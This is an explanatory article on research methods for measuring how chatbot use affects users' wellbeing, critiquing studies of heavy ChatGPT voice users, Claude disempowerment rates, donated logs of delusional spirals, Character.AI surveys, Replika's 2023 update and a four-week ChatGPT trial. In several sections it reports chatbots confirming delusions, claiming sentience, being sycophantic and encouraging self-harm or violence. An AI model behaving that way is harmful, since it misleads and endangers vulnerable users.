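To study change, Phang and colleagues looked only at heavy users with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the heavy group. For each person, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line through those shares. A rising line means that the person's conversations showed the emotional sign the classifier detects more often over time.

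Most users' lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. The researchers conclude that users changed little over the period, but cannot tell whether the exceptions were responding to the model or to events in their lives.

The way the study selected heavy users makes a decline more likely. Users joined the heavy group by ranking in the top 1,000 for voice messages on a single day, and then stayed in it. People selected for an extreme value tend to be closer to their usual level when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

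Imagine users who send 20 voice messages on nine days out of ten, and 200 on the tenth, when something has upset them. On bad days half of their conversations seek emotional support, and on ordinary days 5 per cent do. Only a bad day gets them into the top 1,000. Afterwards they average:

- 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 messages a day;
- 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 per cent of conversations seeking support.

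The records show a fall from 200 messages to 38, and from 50 per cent to 9.5 per cent, although no user has changed. A straight line fitted to 14 days of use, starting with the day of entry, would fall by about 15 percentage points on average. A line fitted to 90 days of use would fall by less than 3 points, so the distortion is worst for people with short records.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people after they were already using voice heavily may bias the results. It could also bias them by missing changes that happened before enrollment. For example, someone who grew attached to the chatbot in her first month and entered the study in her third may show no further change during the study.

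The rising lines should also be read with caution. On a day with one conversation, the share can only be 0 or 100 per cent, and across thousands of records that vary this much, some lines will rise by chance. Leaving out each person's day of entry would help with the first problem. Fitting the same lines to the random sample would help with both, but the analysis over time covers only heavy users.

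### A week of Claude conversations

Anthropic's researchers used similar methods in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which drew a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week of consumer traffic in December 2025. Random sampling avoids picking people on their most extreme day, but the rates are per conversation, so a person who had 50 conversations that week had 50 chances to be in the sample.

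The team looked for what it calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has this if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated risk factors such as emotional attachment, and checked for signs that harm had already happened.

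| What the classifier found | Example | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | The user ends a relationship because of it | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | The user regrets sending a message that Claude wrote | 0.018% |

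Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the total.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as that person 74 per cent of the time and came within one step 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is lenient because a "severe" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one.

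Fifty conversations also can't show whether a rate below one in 1,000 is right. If 40 conversations in 100,000 are severe and the classifier finds them all, but it also mislabels one in 2,500 of the others as severe, it adds about 40 false cases and doubles the reported rate. Someone would have to read thousands of ordinary conversations to notice such an error. In a test, the screening step also missed cases, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture and should not be read as precise rates.

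The researchers think the measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is plausible, but the classifiers for actual harm also had the least testing, on a handful of positive examples, so the true rates could also be lower than measured.

The researchers analysed each conversation in the December sample separately, so the sample cannot show how a user changes over time. To cover a longer period, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

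The people in the sample could be different each month, so the rise does not establish that users are becoming more dependent on Claude. Sharma and colleagues point out that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings. The rise could even come from better models, because users would have fewer failures to complain about. If 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, the rate is 2 per cent. If 400 complaints about broken code then disappear, the same 20 conversations make up 3.3 per cent.

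Researchers can help separate such explanations by following groups of people who started at the same time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a longitudinal study of real conversations with language models, splits users by start date in one analysis. New users then can't change the makeup of earlier groups, although people who leave still can.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This is evidence that some real users reward harmful replies, at least at the time, as Williams and colleagues assumed in their training experiment. Users rated conversations less favorably than average when there were signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their own values.

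Training doesn't necessarily reinforce the replies that users approve of. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores replies by what people are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

### Logs from people who report harm

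Researchers outside chatbot companies mostly depend on users who donate their own chats. Donated chats can show one person's use over months, which a random sample of single conversations cannot.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The participants came through a public call for volunteers, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The earlier statistical model by Mehta and colleagues also used chats from 19 people and almost as many messages, and the two teams share members, so the two sets of cases are probably not independent.

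A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message for 28 behaviours. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages and a claim or suggestion that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

The checks on these labels were unusually thorough. The researchers compared the model's labels for 560 messages with the majority view of three human raters, and the labels matched 77.9 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57 against the human majority, and the humans scored 0.61 among themselves. So some of the disagreement comes from categories vague enough for informed people to apply differently.

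Two researchers also read every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts:

| Label | Messages the model labelled | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 81 | 69 (85%) |
| Violent thoughts about others | 133 | 82 (62%) |

If people hadn't read the messages that the model labelled as violent, the count would have been more than 60 per cent too high. But this check can't reveal violent messages that the model missed. OpenAI's analysis had no such check because its privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations.

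The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 per cent of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent. They discouraged violence after only 16.7 per cent of the violent messages. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17 per cent in another.

These percentages don't measure how common such conversations are among users in general, since all 19 people are in the study because something went wrong. The study also has no comparison group. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding, but the figure might be just as high for people who used the same chatbots and came to no harm.

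A similar problem affects the finding on romance. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may be more likely to send them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Donors can at least tell researchers about life away from the chatbot. For some of the 19 donors, journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in the chats. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relies entirely on 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm. Such reports can cover a lost job or a broken marriage that never came up in a chat, but they depend on memory and on what the person now believes the chatbot did.

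Donations from people who haven't reported harm are selective too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) drew on an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats, but 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The researchers warn that users choose what to share. A donor can send a sweet conversation and keep back a humiliating one. A few people can also dominate such a collection. The 47 Replika transcripts had a median length of 30 turns but an average of 564.

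### What the log doesn't record

A single log can prove that something happens. Moore and colleagues read real messages in which people expressed suicidal thoughts, so classifier error can't account for those messages. Random samples also give a rough estimate of how often something happens and in which kinds of conversation. If the company can link conversations to accounts, as OpenAI did, researchers can also see how unevenly it is spread across users.

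Finding out whether the chatbot changed those users is much harder. Suppose Ana, whose loneliness was the earlier example, stops writing to her chatbot in April. She may have made new friends, switched to a rival chatbot, or become too ill to write, and the log looks the same in each case. If she instead moves only her emotional conversations to Replika, the original company's records will show her becoming less emotional, even if she now spends every evening talking to a chatbot. OpenAI's analysis also required 14 days of use, which removes many people who left quickly, including any who did so because the chatbot upset them.

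A log also contains only the replies of the model that Ana used. A researcher could send her old messages to a different model, but her second message answered the original model's reply, so from that point the test has the same flaw as a fixed script. Comparing her with somebody who used the other model brings back self-selection, because people may choose a chatbot for its personality.

### Who can check the results

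OpenAI and Anthropic hold the conversations behind the two largest studies here. Both teams published their classifier prompts, so outsiders can apply the same labels to other conversations. But outsiders can't repeat the counts on the original conversations, or check whether something labeled a "pet name" came from a short story. Even OpenAI's own team would struggle to do that, because it stored the labels for the study but not the text. *Who's in Charge?* had four authors, two of whom worked outside Anthropic, but an Anthropic researcher did all of the experimental analysis.

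Studies of donated chats differ in how much material they make public. Moore and colleagues released their labelling tool and the labels it produced. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* keeps the original reports private but says that requests for the coded data will be considered.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which worrying use did not lead to reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially useful because they could begin to provide the comparison group that the 19 donated logs lack.

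Companies have given outsiders more limited data. РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report based on coverage by Axios, describes a test of dozens of chatbots in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the researchers with anonymised patterns of user requests. These patterns probably make the simulated users more realistic, but they don't let anyone follow a real person from one month to the next. An outsider wanting to repeat the three-month ChatGPT analysis without each user's day of entry would still have to ask OpenAI to run it.

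## Do heavy users fare worse because of the chatbot?

Conversation logs contain little about how people are doing away from the chatbot, so researchers also use surveys. *Living with AI Companions* cites several studies that link companion chatbot use to greater loneliness. Such a link can appear even if chatbots have no effect on anyone.

### A gap without an effect

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 are lonely. A companion chatbot comes out, and 40 per cent of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Nobody's loneliness changes. A researcher who surveys them all a year later gets these results:

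| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 70 | 190 | 63% |
| Everyone else | 180 | 630 | 810 | 22% |

Heavy users are almost three times as likely to be lonely as everyone else. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots heavily, which would be reverse causation, but a single survey can't show this because the results would look the same if heavy use had made people lonely. Comparisons between minutes of use and outcomes in the four-week ChatGPT trial have the same problem, since participants decided how long to chat.

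If the researcher had also measured loneliness at the start and compared people who were equally lonely then, the gap in this example would disappear. But the less accurately loneliness is measured, the less of the gap this adjustment removes.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 lonely people deny being lonely in the first survey and admit it in the second, and that 40 of those 100 are heavy users. The researcher then counts 800 people as not lonely in the first survey, including 110 heavy users. A year later, 40 of those 110 say they are lonely (36 per cent), compared with 60 of the other 690 (9 per cent). Heavy use therefore seems to cause loneliness, even though the researcher has adjusted for the loneliness people reported at the start.

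Unmeasured traits cause the same problem. A woman whose marriage is failing may truthfully say in January that she isn't lonely, start talking to a chatbot in February and get divorced in June. Adjusting for her age, marital status and loneliness in January would not help, because she looked like her happily married neighbour on all three.

### A year with Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* improves on a single survey by following the same people over time. It surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again after an average of 12 months. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

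The surveys covered three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. Wellbeing was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. The researchers then fitted two equations for each kind of engagement:

- later engagement = a × earlier engagement + other factors
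- later wellbeing = r × earlier wellbeing + b × later engagement + c × earlier engagement + other factors

Here c is the direct link between earlier engagement and later wellbeing, and a × b is the indirect link through later engagement. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. For intensity of use, a was 0.42 and b was −0.08, which gives an indirect link of about −0.03.

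| Kind of engagement | Direct link | Indirect link |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 |
| Companionship, judged from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from a multiple-choice question and a later rating | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Confiding in the chatbot | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 |

These numbers are small. Judging by the spread of the six ratings, a standard deviation of wellbeing was about 1.4 points, so −0.03 is roughly 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Three of the four indirect links were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, with p-values of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048. A strict correction for running four tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and none of them would pass.

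The lack of a direct link doesn't rule out harm. If chatbots lower wellbeing only while people keep using them, the whole effect should run through later engagement. But the case for harm then depends on b, the link between later engagement and later wellbeing, and the researchers measured both in the same survey.

A participant, Ben, might be fine at the first survey and then lose his girlfriend in a breakup in month eleven. By the second survey he feels worse, sees fewer people and talks to a chatbot every evening. Adjusting for earlier wellbeing does not remove the problem, because he was fine at the first survey. If enough participants are like Ben, b will be negative even if the chatbot does nothing or cheers them up a little.

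The researchers also tested whether chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives another indirect link of about −0.02, and the results for companionship and confiding were similar. All three of these measurements come from the second survey. The first survey didn't ask about time with other people, so the study can't show whether heavy users' time with others had fallen or had always been low. The wellbeing score also includes loneliness, belonging and support, so it would probably rise with human company even if chatbots had no effect.

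To check whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated engagement at points between the two surveys by mixing the two measured values in different proportions and adding random noise. The link with wellbeing was negative in every mix, but it weakened as the earlier survey was given more weight. A short-lived harmful effect of chatbot use would produce this pattern, but so would people using chatbots more when they already felt low. The simulation adds no information about what people did between the surveys, so it can't show which explanation is right.

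The first survey also didn't measure participants' wellbeing before they started using Character.AI. Participants had to have used it for over a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. If the chatbots did most of their harm in the first few weeks, the first survey's wellbeing scores already reflected that harm, and adjusting for those scores would hide it. The study did not include people who tried the service and quickly left.

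### Who came back

Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 among all 1,182 participants in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, as were single people and less intensive users, so some or all of the drop could come from the change in who answered.

Only 37 per cent of participants answered the follow-up, mainly because about 60 per cent were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them and which pays people to take part in research. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact, about nine in ten answered, so few can have declined because they didn't want to talk about their chatbot. Still, people may leave Prolific for reasons connected with their wellbeing, such as finding a good job.

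This kind of loss can make a harmless chatbot look harmful. Suppose that 200 heavy users and 200 light users take part, and that after a year half of each group feel better and half feel worse. In most cases 40 per cent of people return, but among heavy users who feel better only 20 per cent do. The second survey then includes:

- 40 heavy users who feel worse and 20 who feel better, so 67 per cent feel worse;
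- 40 light users who feel worse and 40 who feel better, so 50 per cent feel worse.

If the heavy users who felt worse had disappeared instead, the chatbot would look beneficial.

The researchers used a Heckman correction to deal with this. They first used each participant's answers to the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. For everyone who returned, they then calculated the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for people who had been less likely to return. It is about 0.35 for someone with an 80 per cent chance and 1.4 for someone with a 20 per cent chance. Adding this ratio to the equations adjusts for unmeasured differences between those who returned and those who didn't, if those differences follow the statistical pattern the method assumes.

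The method works best with a factor that affects whether people return but isn't otherwise related to their wellbeing. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned. But someone who completes thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or at home all day, and either could affect wellbeing. The correction term in the wellbeing equations was close to zero, so the method detected no sign of bias from some people not returning. The researchers acknowledge that it can't remove all bias from factors they didn't observe.

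The researchers also scored later engagement as zero for the 108 people who had stopped, which would be misleading for anyone who had moved to another companion app. Leaving out all 108 produced similar results.

Despite these problems, following people for a year is an advance. Because the researchers knew people's wellbeing at the start, stable differences in loneliness, as in the invented example, can explain much less of what they found. They could also see how habits develop over a year, which a month-long study cannot show. About three-quarters of those who returned were still using the chatbots, and people who had used them intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later.

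The small links also make it less likely that a year of more intensive use greatly lowers the average person's wellbeing. But they don't rule out a large effect on a few people. The study also had no group of people who had never used a companion chatbot.

### Before and after a first post about Replika

Researchers can use old social media posts to look back at people's lives before they mentioned a chatbot. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum on Reddit. They collected each person's Reddit posts and comments from the year before and the year after that person first wrote on any Replika forum.

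The researchers compared them with people who wrote on forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who wrote on forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who wrote about films or cute animals and had never posted about AI assistants. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned each person an arbitrary one.

Film fans and Replika users may differ in many ways, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of being in the Replika group from earlier posts, based on how often the person posted, which words they used, and how often their posts suggested depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then compared only people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users, so the results don't cover more than 40 per cent of the original group.

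For each outcome, they then calculated a difference-in-differences:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The main outcomes were the shares of posts that word-based classifiers labelled as showing signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Language in posts | Compared with general chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
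|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine differences were statistically significant. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign.

These numbers show the effects of Replika only if, without it, the users' language would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. This is called the parallel trends assumption. The calculation removes differences between the groups that stay the same over time, such as one group always being gloomier, but not a change that happens to one group at about the time it starts posting. For instance, one of 18 companion chatbot users interviewed by researchers had given a chatbot a celebrity persona because it resembled a late girlfriend. If many people turn to Replika after a death, their posts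 would become sadder with or without it.

The starting date is also doubtful because it marks a person's first post about Replika, which may come months after they first used it and may have been prompted by something going wrong. Yuan and colleagues also don't mention excluding the Replika forums when they measured outcomes. In one example they paraphrase, a person who was losing friends asked whether Replika would be worth the cost. A post like that could raise the person's measured loneliness even though they were already lonely and were only asking about the app.

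The matching may have produced some of the result. In the paper's results table, the mean difference in lonely language is only 0.03 for the Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups. So the gap seems to come mostly from a fall in the comparison groups.

Regression to the mean, which also complicated OpenAI's analysis of heavy voice users, could cause such a fall. Suppose that 1 per cent of Replika users' posts sound lonely in a normal year, but only 0.5 per cent of film fans' posts do. Matching film fans to Replika users tends to select fans who were having an unusually lonely year, in which 1 per cent of their posts sounded lonely. The next year they return to 0.5 per cent, while the Replika users stay at 1 per cent. Subtracting the film fans' change from the Replika users' change gives (1 − 1) − (0.5 − 1) = +0.5 percentage points, about what the study found, even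 if Replika had no effect.

The researchers plotted each group's language over the year before the starting date and saw no systematic divergence. The check is sensible but can't exclude this explanation, because matching the groups on that year's posts makes them look alike in that year. The researchers acknowledge that the study cannot establish causation.

### When the company changes the chatbot

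People choose when to start using Replika, but not when the company changes it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that had taken part in it the day before now answered "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

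De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from about 93 to 374 a day, and the share that were negative rose by 11 percentage points. The negative share had fallen by about 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 (0.13 per cent) to 63 out of 9,721 (0.65 per cent).

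This assumes that the forums would have carried on much as before if the company had not changed the chatbot. For the outcry, that is easy to believe, because it came soon after the change and there was no similar jump in the earlier year. If the company had removed role-play only in Italy, users in other countries would have provided a better comparison for estimating what would have happened without the change.

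It is harder to say whether users' mental health got worse. When the number of posts quadruples, different people may be posting. Someone who had been depressed since autumn but wrote about it only when the forum filled with unhappy messages would count toward the increase.

The researchers also read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described such struggles, and in 32 of those the user blamed changes in Replika. These posts are better evidence than a word count, but they still rely on people's own explanations of why they felt bad. De Freitas and colleagues write in their abstract that the update triggered "mourning and deteriorated mental health", but they also say that this analysis can't establish causation.

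In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. It later announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found emotional attachment to the model in about 27 per cent of 1,482 of their posts and practical dependence on it in about 13 per cent. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers many more posts and classifies 8,548 of them, or about 15 per cent, as mainly about experiences with GPT-4o.

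These percentages describe only the protest, because people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch had no reason to use the hashtag. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study that compared Reddit reactions to the arrival of GPT-5 with reactions to Replika's update. Both changes annoyed people, but Replika's led to more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health. The stronger reaction might reflect deeper attachment to companion chatbots, but the two companies also had different users and made different changes.

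When a company replaces one model with another, the same people start talking to a chatbot that was trained differently. Researchers could then learn whether the new model affected them differently, if nothing else changed at the same time and people didn't leave. In this case, OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Once people could choose between the models, any comparison of their users would again be open to self-selection.

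If an outage affected only one region, researchers could compare people there with people elsewhere, who would still have the chatbot. They would have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption would fail if a storm caused the outage by cutting off the electricity, since a night without power can affect people's mood by itself. If the outage lasted only a few hours, researchers could learn only how people spend an evening without the chatbot, and some people would probably use a rival one instead.

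### Losing a chatbot is different from never having had one

Even a perfect study of Replika's update would measure the effect of a loss. If people felt worse without the chatbot, that would not show that it had been making them feel better. Similarly, coffee drinkers who stop suddenly can get headaches, but this does not mean that they had fewer headaches than people who never drank coffee.

Consider two invented cases, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4:

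| | If they had never used the chatbot | While using it | After losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had helped | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| The chatbot had harmed | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

In both cases, losing the chatbot raises loneliness from 2.3 to 2.8. A study of the loss would show the same increase whether the chatbot had made people less lonely or lonelier. The cases differ in the first column, which can't be filled in with data from the people who lost the chatbot, because they had all used it.

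How people lose a chatbot also matters. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites earlier work in which people felt less loss if someone had warned them before an immersive conversation with an AI ended. In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users expected to mourn at about 51 on a scale from 0 to 100 if the update made their companion cold and uninterested, compared with 8 if nothing changed. When the researchers added that users could switch back to the old version, expected mourning fell to 39 for the cold companion but rose to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the offer made people suspect that something had changed.

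These are predictions about an imagined update, but the researchers randomly assigned the versions, so the differences between them are easier to interpret than the forum posts. People had the same past use in mind in both versions with a cold companion, and only the options for going back differed. Part of what people feel after a real update may therefore be a reaction to how the company handled it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) similarly reports that some users who commented on age limits for companion apps wanted time to adjust and something to use instead.

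To find out what happens when people start using a chatbot, researchers would need an event that gives people access, such as a release that reaches some regions months before others. They would then compare people who gained access with people who had not yet used the chatbot and so could not be affected by losing it.

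## What did the four-week ChatGPT trial of 2025 establish?

People in the surveys and forum studies chose their own chatbots and how much to use them. In a trial published in March 2025, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and, for most participants, what to talk about. Participants still chose how long to chat beyond a minimum of five minutes a day, and most of the confusion about the trial comes from results that depend on that choice.

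### How the trial worked

The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI, which makes the product they were testing. They asked participants to use ChatGPT every day for 28 days and gave each person one of three modes:

- text;
- a neutral voice;
- an engaging voice, meant to sound more expressive.

Each person also had one of three kinds of conversation: open-ended, personal or non-personal. People in the open-ended condition could talk about anything, while the researchers prescribed the topics in the other two. Combined with the three modes, this made nine conditions. The analysis covers 981 people, about 109 per condition, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

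The trial measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person struggles to control. The loneliness questionnaire had eight questions, each scored from 1 to 4.

On average, people used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Time spent also differed between the modes:

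| Mode | Average minutes a day | Total over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | About 2 hours |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | About 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | About 2 hours 52 minutes |

The researchers used rules of thumb to estimate how long people in the text group spent typing and reading. The estimate is below the five minutes a day that everyone was supposed to do. Either many people in the text group did less than they were asked, or the rules of thumb missed some of their time.

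### Two versions of the paper

In the March version, Fang and colleagues reported that people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who had used text for the same number of minutes. This advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Phang and colleagues, whose paper on ChatGPT conversations appeared alongside the trial, also wrote that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration".

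The team later revised the paper. The abstract of the new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

| | March 2025 version | Revised abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness and dependence at equal minutes, with a smaller advantage at high use | No significant effect |
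| Personal topics compared with open-ended conversation | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence | No significant effect |
| People who used the chatbot more | Worse on all four outcomes | "Consistently worse outcomes" |

Both abstracts report 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, so the difference can't come from adding participants. The revised abstract doesn't describe what changed in the analysis. The team may have stopped holding minutes constant, applied a stricter standard for significance, or done something else.

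The revised conclusion is the one to cite, but the old one still circulates. For example, a research repository at Stanford lists the trial by Fang and colleagues with the March abstract.

The two conclusions are compatible, because voice can look helpful when we compare people who used the chatbot for the same number of minutes and still make no difference to the people assigned to it.

### Comparing people at equal minutes

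Four hypothetical people would use a text chatbot for 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes a day and have loneliness scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 at the end of the month. Using voice instead would make each of them chat for one minute longer a day and would change nothing else.

| | Loneliness, with either mode | Minutes with text | Minutes with voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Bill | 2.0 | 4 | 5 |
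| Cora | 2.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 2.4 | 6 | 7 |

A trial would assign many people like each of these four to text and the same number of each to voice. Average loneliness would be 2.1 in both groups, correctly showing that voice has no effect on it.

A researcher who holds minutes constant would instead find that voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.2 points. At five minutes a day, the voice users are people like Bill, who score 2.0, and the text users are people like Cora, who score 2.2. But Bill and Cora are not comparable, because Bill would have used text for only four minutes. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, and matching them on minutes made them different again.

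These numbers are invented to illustrate how a false benefit can arise. They are not evidence that the benefit in the March version arose this way.

When a researcher fits straight lines like these, the two answers are connected by a simple sum:

difference between the groups = difference at equal minutes + (extra loneliness per minute × extra minutes)

In the example, this is 0 = −0.2 + (0.2 × 1). In the real trial, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 1.81 minutes a day more than people with text. If each extra minute was associated with 0.05 more points of loneliness, a voice chatbot with no effect on loneliness would look 0.09 points better than text at equal minutes.

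Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. That would remove the false benefit if Ada, Bill, Cora and Dev had been as lonely at the start as they were at the end and the questionnaire had measured it accurately. But suppose all four began the month at 1.8, and Bill then had a bad month, Cora a worse one and Dev the worst, which led them to chat more. Adjusting for identical starting scores changes nothing, so voice again looks better by 0.2 points.

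With slightly different numbers, the false benefit even fades at high use, as the benefit in the March version did. Suppose voice adds 1.5 minutes for Ada, 1 for Bill, 0.5 for Cora and none for Dev, who was already chatting as long as he wanted to. At five minutes a day, voice still looks 0.2 points better. At six minutes, the comparison is between Dev with voice and Dev with text. He scores 2.4 either way, so the apparent benefit is gone. A real benefit could also fade at high use.

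Errors in the recorded minutes would also distort the comparison. If the rules of thumb missed one minute of everyone's text use, a text user recorded at five minutes really spent six. In the original example that user would be Dev, and voice would look better by 0.4 points. Equal minutes also may not be the right basis for comparison. Most people speak much faster than they type, so five minutes of speech may contain a lot more conversation than five minutes of typing.

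Still, the question behind the adjustment, whether five minutes of voice is better for people than five minutes of text, is a sensible one. To answer it, researchers could assign the length of the conversations as well as the mode, for example by having the software end each one after five minutes. They would then compare everyone assigned to five minutes of voice with everyone assigned to five minutes of text, and both groups would contain the same mix of people.

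### Everyone used ChatGPT

All nine conditions involved ChatGPT, so the trial can't estimate the effect of using it.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the beginning, and they socialised less. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* (2025), a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use ChatGPT, so these changes could reflect the season. They might also come from filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly, or from people having signed up during an unusually lonely week. If loneliness would have fallen further without ChatGPT, using it made people lonelier.

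Comparing the nine conditions with one another can't show whether using ChatGPT itself had an effect. If ChatGPT raised everyone's loneliness by 0.3 points, whatever the mode and topic, this would create no differences between the conditions. "No significant effects of the conditions" therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT had no effect, and it doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT is safe or the claim that it is useless as a comfort.

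The non-personal condition is the trial's closest thing to a neutral comparison, since people in it presumably confided less. But they still talked to the same chatbot every day. Comparing them with the personal group might show the added effect of discussing personal topics, but not the effect of using the chatbot at all.

### A first week without a baseline

The researchers measured loneliness and socialising at the start of the study, but they first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after one week. The delay is understandable, since it's hard to ask people how much they depend on a chatbot they have just received, but it means the results can't show how dependence or problematic use changed during the first week.

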